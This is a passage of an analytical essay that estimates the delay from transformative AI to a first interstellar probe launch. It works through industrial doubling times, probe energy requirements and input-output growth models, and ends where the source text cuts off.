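# How long after transformative AI could the first interstellar launch come? Estimating the delay from industrial doubling times

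## The question and the arithmetic behind it

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, so a probe has to travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light to arrive within a human lifetime. Reaching that speed takes a great deal of energy. If AI systems and robots could run mines, power plants and factories without people, the factories could build more factories, and output could double again and again. A launch far beyond today's industrial capacity might then become possible quite soon. The delay is the number of years from the arrival of such AI to the first launch.

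### Cotra's forecast and the reply to it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, has given one of the shortest estimates. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technology far faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they will probably develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects molecule by molecule).

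Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, found two claims in this forecast. The first, which they consider quite plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it does all of AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a couple of years. This amounts to saying that a shortage of very capable workers is the main thing holding technology back. That may be true, but hardly anyone has checked. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so the wait for a technology has to depend on how hard it is to develop.

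Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the word "develop". A huge research workforce might well produce a sound starship design in two years, but somebody would have to build the power supply before the ship could launch. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Cotra herself placed an immediate leap to nanotechnology and near-light-speed probes at the far end of the range of opinion. She said others expect the same technologies, but only after intermediate stages.

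Denain and Ho proposed defining the technology concretely, stating the assumptions about AI, and then estimating the time or resources needed. The assumptions would cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. For example, one could assume AI that can replace any remote worker and needs one H100, a widely used AI chip, to run. Their example of a technology was the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that can stop at another star and build copies of itself from local material. In their version, the copies then leave for further stars at a large fraction of light speed. A small craft that flies past the nearest star without slowing down would also count as an interstellar launch, but it would need far less energy, so it needs a separate estimate.

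Parts of this work exist already. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets, worked through the physics, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Denain and Ho want to add explicit assumptions about AI. They could name only one public example of work that includes them, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double on a scale of weeks.

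Denain and Ho defend such exercises by citing two early predictions, though they admit to having picked successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before the first rocket got to space, and Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early on communication satellites. Their reply to a different worry, that nobody knows how to model superintelligence, is stronger. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. A calculation that assumes only expert-level ability therefore gives an upper limit on the time, at least if whoever controls the industry wants the thing built. It doesn't give a lower limit, because even if expert-level AIs would need forty years, smarter ones might find a shorter route.

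### When the clock starts

Transformative AI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, including directing robots, at competitive cost. The delay starts when it arrives. The definition doesn't require many robots to exist by then, which matters because full automation of cognitive work, full automation of physical work and the first self-sustaining robot industry may come years apart.

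In January 2026, Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* described a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots behind it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Later that month, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave this a 2.5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. She treated two other milestones as separate events, giving 5% to AI that outperforms the leading human expert in every field and 10% to near-full automation of AI research, which she defined as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter.

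In a further post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separated AI research from AI production, which covers the entire chain of chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Each passes three thresholds. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the humans, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. She guesses that research might take a couple of years to get from adequacy to parity and no more than another year to reach supremacy. Production would follow as AI spread through industry and factories built enough machines for it to operate. She warns that the choice of definition can easily double or triple the forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

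The choice of starting point can change the estimated delay. A count that starts at research supremacy includes the years spent manufacturing robots, while one that starts at production supremacy excludes them. Two people who agree about every physical detail will therefore report different numbers if they start from different points.

Estimates of the gap vary widely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expected AI to beat any human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s, and then to need perhaps another year or two to control enough machinery to do all the work of making more of itself. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, argued for a much longer wait in his published debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He can imagine AI running a society by instructing people through earpieces, but he puts that a decade or more before robots can do everything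 people do at a reasonable cost. His median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten.

Much of this depends on whether today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their brains or their bodies. Cotra leans towards brains, in which case transformative AI would remove most of the obstacle as soon as it arrived. Lee worries about hands that lack a human sense of touch and motors that wear out in a week. He also recalls a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed to work well six years ago but still has not spread everywhere. If he is right, the AI must first design, test and manufacture better bodies, which would add to the delay.

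Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect physical automation to come after cognitive automation, because cognitive tasks are less varied, leave far more data to learn from and avoid the frictions of the physical world. They therefore think the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, will begin before the industrial explosion, in which machines make more machines without human labour and physical production grows very fast. They think the industrial explosion will also start more slowly, since a developer can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI at once, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They do allow for an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, so production could rise considerably before the robots are ready.

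Counting from the arrival of transformative AI mostly avoids the argument about when it will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can agree on the delay. The date still matters somewhat, because more robots and power plants would probably already exist if transformative AI arrived later.

### The formula

The delay has three parts:

**delay = start-up period + sum of the doubling times + fixed delays**

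The start-up period is the time it takes to convert today's economy into one that can reproduce itself at full speed. Most of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee about robot bodies concerns this period. A doubling time is how long a quantity such as industrial output or energy supply takes to double. Fixed delays are waits that a larger industry does not shorten, such as the flight time of cargo between planets or the length of an endurance test. Research can also cause fixed delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but with a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Starship propulsion seems likely to be one of those fields.

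The sum should include only waits that delay the launch. If AI engineers spend four years designing a probe while industry spends six years growing, the design work adds no delay. It adds three years if industry needs only one year to grow.

The number of doublings follows from how much larger industry has to become:

**number of doublings = log2 (required capacity ÷ starting capacity)**

The base-2 logarithm, log2, of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number. Two to the tenth power is 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, a millionfold increase about 20 and a billionfold increase about 30. The starting and required capacities must be in the same unit, such as watts of power supply. Ten doublings take ten years if each lasts a year, or ten months if each lasts a month. If five last a year each and the other five last six months each, the total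 is seven and a half years.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cost-effective robots. Cotra mentions that about 10,000 humanoids are currently produced each year, and asks whether one should extrapolate if output doubled annually. If it did, cumulative production would reach 100 million after a little over 13 years and a billion after about 17. This roughly matches Lee's range, although he reached it by thinking about cost and repairs. If output instead doubled monthly from the same starting rate, cumulative production would reach a billion in less than two years.

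Because the count is logarithmic, mistakes about the size of the task have a limited effect. If a launch needs a thousand times more energy than expected, that adds about ten doublings, whether the first estimate was ten or 30. A mistake about the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole middle term, the time spent doubling. When doublings are fast enough, however, most of the delay comes from the start-up period and fixed delays. With illustrative values of ten doublings, a two-year start-up period and three years of fixed delays, the total is 15 years if doublings are yearly and just under six if they are monthly. Growth twelve times as fast cuts the delay by a factor of only about 2.6, and no further speed-up could bring it below five years.

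### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors give a doubling time and others a growth rate, so one has to convert. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate λ per year is e^(λt) times its starting size after t years. It has doubled when e^(λt) equals 2, which gives

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ λ = 0.693 ÷ λ**

Economists usually quote the percentage increase over a year instead. For an annual increase g, written as a fraction, λ equals ln(1 + g). At 2%, g and λ are nearly the same, but at 1,000%, output is eleven times larger after a year, so g is 10 and λ is 2.4.

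Some discussions of AI and economic growth include rates that high. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin said informed opinion on AI's effect on growth ranges from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to a peak of 1,000% a year or more. Denain and Ho mention arguments that AI could push growth above 30% merely by matching human abilities.

| Growth per year | Continuous rate λ | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
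|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 349 years |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000% | 2.4 | 3.5 months | 2.9 years |
| 409,500% | 8.3 | 1 month | 10 months |

Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.3% would shorten the delay in the first row from 349 years to about 304. On that view of AI, interstellar launches that need an economy a thousand times larger are still centuries away, and probe design makes little difference.

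The percentages in such debates mostly refer to gross domestic product, which is a poor measure here. Denain and Ho point out that an economy could automate fully and grow explosively in every intuitive sense while measured real GDP fell. A launch needs particular physical things, above all energy and the machinery to deliver it, and these may grow at different rates. If robots doubled every year but power supply doubled only every three years, a thousandfold increase in power would still take about 30 years.

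## Choosing the launch target and counting the doublings

The number of doublings depends on the launch target, meaning the specific launch whose requirements are being added up. People use "interstellar launch" for projects with enormously different energy needs. One shot of a gram-scale flyby takes about 2 × 10^14 joules, which requires no growth in the world's energy supply. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy could take 3 × 10^30 joules, which requires nearly 39 doublings. If industry doubled every year, the choice of target alone could shift the expected launch date by almost four decades.

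### Craft that fly past

If any craft sent out of the solar system counts as an interstellar launch, the delay is negative, because NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977. The craft reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. It travels at about 61,000 kilometres per hour and will pass within 1.7 light years of the star Gliese 445 in about 40,000 years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Voyager 1 Set to Reach One Light-Day From Earth on Nov. 18* (2026). A useful target therefore has to include a speed. To reach the nearest star in 80 years, a craft must average about 5% of light speed, roughly 900 times Voyager 1's speed.

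Breakthrough Starshot, which began in 2016, aimed to reach 20% of the speed of light by pushing a very thin reflective sail with light from a huge array of lasers on the ground. In *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, Parkin (2018) searched for the version with the cheapest array. In that design, the sail is 4.1 metres across and carries one gram of instruments, and together they weigh 3.6 grams. The sail accelerates for about nine minutes, and the lasers reach a peak output of 200 gigawatts. Each shot uses 63 gigawatt-hours, of which only about 3% becomes kinetic energy of the craft. Parkin could accept this low efficiency because the energy for each shot costs $6 million, while the array costs $8 billion.

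The whole world uses 63 gigawatt-hours of energy in about 11 seconds, so energy supply doesn't limit the flyby. Peak power is more of a problem, because at Parkin's assumed efficiency of 50%, 200 gigawatts of laser light needs 400 gigawatts of electricity, about an eighth of the world's average electricity use. The design therefore stores the energy beforehand, and storage is its largest expense.

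Lasers are further from being ready. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes an array of 100 million small lasers producing about 100 gigawatts, and puts its size and power about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. Laser prices also have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for the project to cost around $10 billion. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, so the same flyby needs about 17 doublings of the largest laser array but none of energy supply. The 17 doublings measure the gap between the planned array and the best existing one. Automated factories could close that gap without 17 rounds of construction by making the modules in parallel.

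The programme's executive director told Scientific American that it was on hold, as reported in *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects that the programme was paused in 2024, after its first phase had met its aims, and not cancelled. Even by Benford's account, much of the testing is still to come. Light takes up to 134 seconds to travel from the lasers to the sail and back, too long for the beam to be steered after a drifting sail, so the sail has to keep itself centred. For a flyby, the delay after transformative AI would consist mostly of development, testing and building the array, with little waiting for industry to grow.

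Flyby missions still vary widely in payload and speed. In Parkin's model, a payload ten times heavier multiplies the cost of the array by only 2.7, but raising the speed from 20% to 90% of light speed multiplies peak laser power by 120, to 24 terawatts, which is more than the world's total energy supply. Parkin's later paper, *Cost-Optimal System Performance Maps for Laser-Accelerated Sailcraft* (2021), covers payloads from a tenth of a milligram to 100,000 tonnes.

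### Probes that stop and copy themselves

A self-replicating probe has to slow down at its destination, and most of the extra energy this takes goes into carrying the means to brake. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) distinguishes the replicator, which arrives and copies itself, from the whole probe, which also includes the braking rocket. A launcher that stays at home, such as a laser or a coilgun (a long row of electromagnets), gives the probe its initial speed.

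"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a 30-gram replicator, largely by analogy with nature. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can grow into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. At the storage density of DNA, a few grams would hold the AI and all its blueprints. The 30-gram figure was meant to cover the AI, its data and some manipulator arms.

They took their upper bound of 500 tonnes from a much older design. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketched a fusion-powered ship with a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. Some 443 tonnes of that payload would land on a moon of a giant planet and grow into a factory, which would need 500 years to produce one new ship. Freitas's ship carries fuel for departure as well as braking, so it weighs 10.7 million tonnes at the start even though it reaches only 12% of light speed.

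Armstrong and Sandberg avoided most of that by leaving the launcher at home, but their braking rocket still has to obey the rocket equation. Rearranged to give the mass at launch, it is

**launch mass = replicator mass × e^(artanh(v/c) ÷ u)**

where v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. The function artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which accounts for relativity. They calculated u as 0.567 for a rocket that runs on matter and antimatter, 0.0843 for nuclear fusion and 0.0397 for nuclear fission. To stop from half light speed with fission, one divides artanh(0.5), which is 0.549, by 0.0397 and gets 13.8. Since e^13.8 is about a million, every gram that arrives needs about a tonne at launch.

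| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

For a 30-gram replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg picked one speed for each type of rocket and rounded up the launch masses to 5 kilograms for an antimatter probe at 99% of light speed, 15 tonnes for a fusion probe at 80% and 35 tonnes for a fission probe at 50%. The fission probe is the least speculative, so it makes a reasonable standard case.

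Its kinetic energy is

**energy = mc² × (1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) − 1)**

At half light speed, γ − 1 is 0.155, and mc² for a 35,000-kilogram probe is 3.15 × 10^21 joules, so the probe's kinetic energy is 4.87 × 10^20 joules. Sending two such probes to each of the 116 million galaxies they can reach at that speed takes 1.1 × 10^29 joules. The fusion version goes faster and can reach 762 million galaxies, which raises the total to 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The "six hours" in the paper's title is how long a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, would need to power the fusion version.

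### The count from today's supply

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as a little over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules), an average of 19 terawatts. The International Energy Agency's figure, reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), is 655 exajoules, or 20.8 terawatts. A round 20 terawatts lies between the two, and using one estimate instead of the other changes the number of doublings by only about an eighth of a doubling.

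Suppose a launch may use 1% of one year's energy supply. At 20 terawatts, a year's supply is 6.3 × 10^20 joules, so a launch today could use 6.3 × 10^18 joules. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a launcher that converts half of its energy into the probe's motion, so launching the 35-tonne probe needs 9.7 × 10^20 joules. That is 154 times as much as the 1% share, so the energy supply has to double about 7.3 times (log2 of 154), to roughly 3,100 terawatts.

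For the heavy replicator, we can scale everything up in proportion. Its 500 tonnes is 16.7 million times the light replicator's 30 grams, which adds 24 doublings and brings the total to about 31. The probe would weigh 580 million tonnes at launch and take as much energy as nearly 17 million light ones. Sending light probes to every galaxy within reach at half light speed would take only 14 times as much energy as sending this one heavy probe.

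A complete Dyson swarm is a different kind of target because it is a power supply, not a launch. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the swarm turned a third of that into usable power, it would supply 1.3 × 10^26 watts. Reaching that level from today's 20 terawatts would take 42.5 doublings, a 6.3-trillion-fold increase.

| Target | Energy drawn | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager-type craft | already launched | 0 |
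| 3.6-gram flyby at 20% of light speed | 2.3 × 10^14 J | 0 |
| 30-gram replicator, fission brake, 20% | 1.8 × 10^16 J | 0 |
| 30-gram replicator, fusion brake, 50% | 5.6 × 10^17 J | 0 |
| 30-gram replicator, fission brake, 50% (the 35-tonne probe) | 9.7 × 10^20 J | 7.3 |
| 500-tonne replicator, fission brake, 20% | 3.1 × 10^23 J | 15.6 |
| 500-tonne replicator, fusion brake, 50% | 9.4 × 10^24 J | 20.5 |
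| 500-tonne replicator, fission brake, 50% | 1.6 × 10^28 J | 31.3 |
| Every reachable galaxy, 30-gram replicators, fission or fusion | 2.3 × 10^29 to 2.7 × 10^30 J | 35.1 to 38.7 |
| Full Dyson swarm | supplies 1.3 × 10^26 W | 42.5 |

Each count uses the 1% budget, except in the Voyager and swarm rows. The 35-tonne probe would require less than one doubling if a society devoted its entire energy supply to it for a year, and between ten and eleven if it devoted only 0.1%.

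The rows for 20% of light speed apply Armstrong and Sandberg's equations to a slower launch than they considered. They wanted high speeds because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which doesn't affect a mission to the nearest star. At 20% of light speed, the trip takes about 21 years instead of eight and a half, but the light probe's launch mass falls from 31 tonnes to 5 kilograms, and the heavy replicator needs about 16 doublings instead of 31. Today's energy supply would be enough to launch a 30-gram replicator if the replicator and a working launcher already existed.

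The first probe to leave might not be the first to arrive. If the energy supply doubled every year, the 35-tonne probe could leave about seven years after a slow one and still arrive about five years earlier. Waiting would therefore make sense if the goal were the earliest arrival, but not if it were only the earliest launch.

None of these launches needs a complete swarm. With the 1% budget, launching the heavy replicator at half light speed needs about 0.04% of a swarm's output. The exception would be sending 500-tonne replicators to every reachable galaxy, which Armstrong and Sandberg calculated would take the full swarm 938 years with fission rockets and 11,400 years with fusion.

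### How far to trust the probe designs

The 30-gram replicator has the least support. An acorn grows in soil that other organisms have prepared, with air and water around it, and it doesn't have to make computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that an asteroid is a harsher place and answered that the replicator would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. That doesn't show that the tools to make lasers and chips would fit into 30 grams. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) estimated that a small probe built with current and near-term technology could reproduce 70% of its own mass, as long as it brought its microchips and other microelectronics from home. It could make copies only until the chips ran out.

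Each tenfold increase in the replicator's mass adds 3.3 doublings. If the smallest workable replicator weighs 30 kilograms, the fission launch at half the speed of light needs about 17 doublings instead of seven. It seems better to treat the 500-tonne figure as a plausible heavy case than as a proven upper limit. Freitas called the design behind it a preliminary sketch, scaled many of its parts from an earlier starship study, and did not check most of the resulting masses in detail.

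AI researchers could also work on reducing the replicator's mass while the factories multiply. If industry doubled every year, shrinking the replicator from 500 tonnes to 30 grams would bring the launch forward by 24 years. If it doubled every month, the same reduction would save only two years, and building the heavy replicator might be quicker than designing the light one.

Armstrong and Sandberg suspected that their assumption about fission efficiency was too generous. They assumed that the rocket would extract 90% of the theoretical energy of its uranium, that 95% of its mass would be fuel, and that it would feed the remaining structure into its exhaust as it went. They noted that current reactor designs could exceed 50% of the theoretical maximum. At 50%, with everything else unchanged, the launch mass for a 30-gram replicator rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,500, which adds almost seven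 doublings and makes the count for the standard case roughly twice as high.

Armstrong and Sandberg also raised the energy requirement by leaving out magnetic sails, which would slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field and thin gas it flies through. If such a sail could do all the braking and weighed almost nothing, launching the heavy replicator at half the speed of light would take about 11 doublings, and launching the light one would take less than four times the energy of a Starshot flyby. They excluded magnetic sails to be conservative, and it is hard to say whether that outweighs their optimism about fission.

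At these speeds, a speck of dust far too small to see hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive impacts up to that energy. They used dust densities for the space between galaxies, but acknowledged that space inside a galaxy contains so much more matter that launching at other galaxies directly from the Sun might not work. In that case, they proposed setting up staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way (a parsec is 3.26 light years). The launch to other galaxies would then have to wait thousands of years for an earlier wave of probes to reach those points, and faster industrial growth could not shorten that wait.

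The trip to the nearest star is less hazardous, because the path is about three billion times shorter than the longest one they considered. But they also assumed that the probe could fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. Thirty-five tonnes of uranium in that shape would be a rod 18 kilometres long. A rod one metre wide would be a little over two metres long, but it would have nearly 8,000 times the frontal area and would probably need a shield. A shield dropped before braking would add only its own weight at launch, while one that had to arrive with the replicator would add a tonne at launch for every gram.

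The estimate of seven doublings comes from one particular set of choices, and launching a single self-replicating probe could require anywhere from zero to more than 30.

### One unit at a time

The table counts doublings of total energy supply, but a launcher runs on electricity. Fossil fuels still make up 86% of total supply, and much of their energy escapes as heat. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which averages 3.3 terawatts. Starting from electricity use instead adds 2.6 doublings to each target that needs growth, so the 35-tonne probe goes from seven doublings to about ten.

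At Parkin's price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for the 35-tonne probe costs $27 trillion. If world output is about $115 trillion a year and the project may spend 1% of it, the economy needs between four and five doublings. But the launch would use a year and a half of the world's energy supply, and nobody could buy that much at today's price. Equipment to store all that energy for a single burst would cost over $13 quadrillion at Parkin's assumed $50 per kilowatt-hour, which raises the count in money to between 13 and 14 doublings. A launcher that pushed the probe gently for months would need far less storage.

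The mass constraint may be a single material. The 580-million-tonne probe would be mostly uranium-235, the rare form that reactors use. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium. At the natural proportion of uranium-235, that would fuel only about 40 such probes, although a swarm would have enough energy to launch thousands of them a year. The scarce material for Freitas's ship is helium-3, and the ship needs about six million tonnes of it.

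The number of doublings is different if we count collector area instead of energy supply. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for building a swarm out of Mercury starts from one square kilometre of solar panels, and a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres. That takes 55 doublings of area, compared with 42.5 of energy supply, because the first square kilometre produces much less power than the world does today. Counting collector mass could give another number. Half of Mercury, spread over the sphere, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, but the reflecting film might need to be only a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The thinner film would take about nine fewer doublings of mass for the same area, ignoring the struts that support it.

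Each count of doublings is valid as long as it is paired with the doubling time of the same quantity. The Energy Institute reports that total energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and solar power by 30%, which correspond to doubling times of 41 years and 2.6 years. Total supply needs 7.3 doublings to launch the 35-tonne probe, which would take about 300 years at the 2025 rate. Solar supplied only 8.7% of the world's electricity, somewhat less than 0.3 terawatts, so it would need 13.4 doublings to reach the required 3,100 terawatts. That would take 35 years even if solar could keep up its 2025 pace. Multiplying total supply's 7.3 doublings by solar's 2.6 years would mix the two quantities and wrongly give a wait of 19 years.

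## How fast automated industry could double at first

At its 2025 growth rate, the world's energy supply takes 41 years to double. Industry grows this slowly partly because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories but not its workforce could staff only half of them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). If AI and robots did the work, factories could produce their own workforce. Growth would then depend on how long existing machines, buildings and power plants take to produce an equal stock of new ones.

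There are two ways to estimate the initial doubling time of automated industry. The simpler one divides the cost of a factory or robot by what it earns in a year. The more thorough one traces what every industry has to buy from every other. Both assume roughly today's technology and plenty of cheap AI labour, and both point to a doubling time of about a year, give or take a factor of two.

### Payback times

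The payback time is how long a machine or factory must run to produce as much value as went into building it. Davidson and Hadshar calculated it for US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They give both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would reproduce its capital in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years.

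If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, capital grows at 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. Their estimate of about two years ignores this compounding. With continuous reinvestment and no wear, the doubling time is about 70% of the payback time. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar made several adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, and robots would cost something too, but automated factories could run day and night, which they think more than makes up for it. Finally, they suggest that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less. This last adjustment accounts for nearly all of the reduction, so the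 result depends heavily on how much better AI could run a factory.

Their other calculation starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume it would get twice as much done per hour as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

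Davidson and Hadshar then raised this figure considerably. A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in a year, the factories have to double too, and each year's robots have to cover the full cost of the new factories, which makes this part of the price ten times higher. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Both problems shrink if the doubling takes two years. A robot would earn $480,000 in that time, nearly five times its price, and the factory cost would be five times higher instead of ten. They therefore raised the estimate to one or two years, then lowered it to about a year or less because AI would do the design and office work that may account for half of a robot's cost.

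Their conclusions don't quite match. The main text of the note gives a doubling time on the order of a year, and in a forum summary Davidson and Hadshar say that the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. But the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades", just after giving reasons to expect the shorter end of the range. Their arithmetic supports one to two years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years with human workers, although the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

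Neither calculation covers the whole supply chain. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which need their own mines, power stations and railways. A robot's price includes what its parts cost today, but it doesn't show how quickly the suppliers could expand.

### Counting the whole supply chain

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to keep track of these links. They record what each industry buys from the others to make its product, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles the tables every five years from a survey of businesses, most recently for 2017. Companion tables record each industry's buildings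 and equipment.

From these tables one can calculate the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. A toy economy with two industries shows how this works:

- A machine in a steel mill makes two tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year, and each new machine takes two tonnes of steel.
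- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose there are 90 machines, with 60 in the mills and 30 in the shop. The mills make 120 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the shop needs to build 60 machines. Nine machines wear out each year, so the economy gains a net 51. The growth rate is 51 ÷ 90 = 0.57 per year, and the doubling time is 1.2 years.

The economy grows more slowly with any other split. With 45 machines in each industry, the mills supply only enough steel for 45 new machines, half the shop stands idle, and the growth rate falls to 0.40. The economy grows fastest with one particular mix of industries, and it can keep that mix because every industry then expands at the same rate.

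With hundreds of industries the sums are longer, but the principle is the same. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out capital and what goes into new capital:

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here x is the list of yearly outputs and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the replacements it needs and B the capital it has to hold. In the toy economy, producing m machines a year takes 2m tonnes of steel. The mills need half a machine for each tonne they produce a year, and the shop needs half a machine for each machine it produces a year, so 1.5m machines are in use. New machines have to cover growth and wear, so m = (g + 0.1) × 1.5m, which again gives g = 0.57. For the real tables, a computer finds the highest g at which every industry can meet its orders.

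Speeding up only one industry has a limited effect. If the machine shop became infinitely fast, nearly all the machines could move to the mills, but the mills would still make only enough steel each year for one new machine per existing machine. The growth rate would rise only from 0.57 to 0.90.

### The estimate from US data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the 2017 US tables in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Part 1 covers 398 industries, plus two that Binder added for making robot bodies and running data centres. It assumes full automation but no other new technology.

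The growth rate depends on how many hours the equipment runs. Binder's "emergency" case assumes every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, except for realistic maintenance stops. With free labour, the economy could then grow at 0.85 per year. Including the cost of robots and chips reduces this to 0.788, a doubling time of ten to eleven months.

Robots and chips have little effect on the doubling time because they pay for themselves so quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. On a central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, it could do the work of about 130 people and pay for itself in under three weeks. The economy still takes most of a year to double because it also has to reproduce its mills, power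 lines and factory buildings. In the fastest-growing mix of output, robots and data centres together make up about 2%, construction nearly a fifth, and machinery 17%, which is 16 times its present share.

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.46 per year and the doubling time rises to 18 months. Binder later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, but cutting the growth rate by more than 40% seems significant to me for a launch that needs many doublings.

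 Over seven doublings, it adds more than four years.

The expensive case may also be more realistic at the start. On Binder's central assumptions, robots and computers do a job for roughly 8% of a human wage. But transformative AI only has to be competitive with people, so its costs when it arrives could be closer to the tenfold case. Binder expects the cost to fall to a fraction of that within a year, which would make the delay short. However, the computing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, and Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needs a thousand times more computing power.

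Part 1 goes on to add further corrections. Converted from growth rates into months, the doubling times are:

| Corrections, each added to those above | Present-day hours | Emergency | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Part of output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

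Binder thinks an automated economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Coarser data for other industrial countries give similar results, so the estimate doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the United States.

These rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to reach them immediately, as Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains. The rates are also upper limits. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

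### How much output goes back into growth

Consumption has a larger effect than any other correction in the table. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, give a simple formula for capital that reproduces itself:

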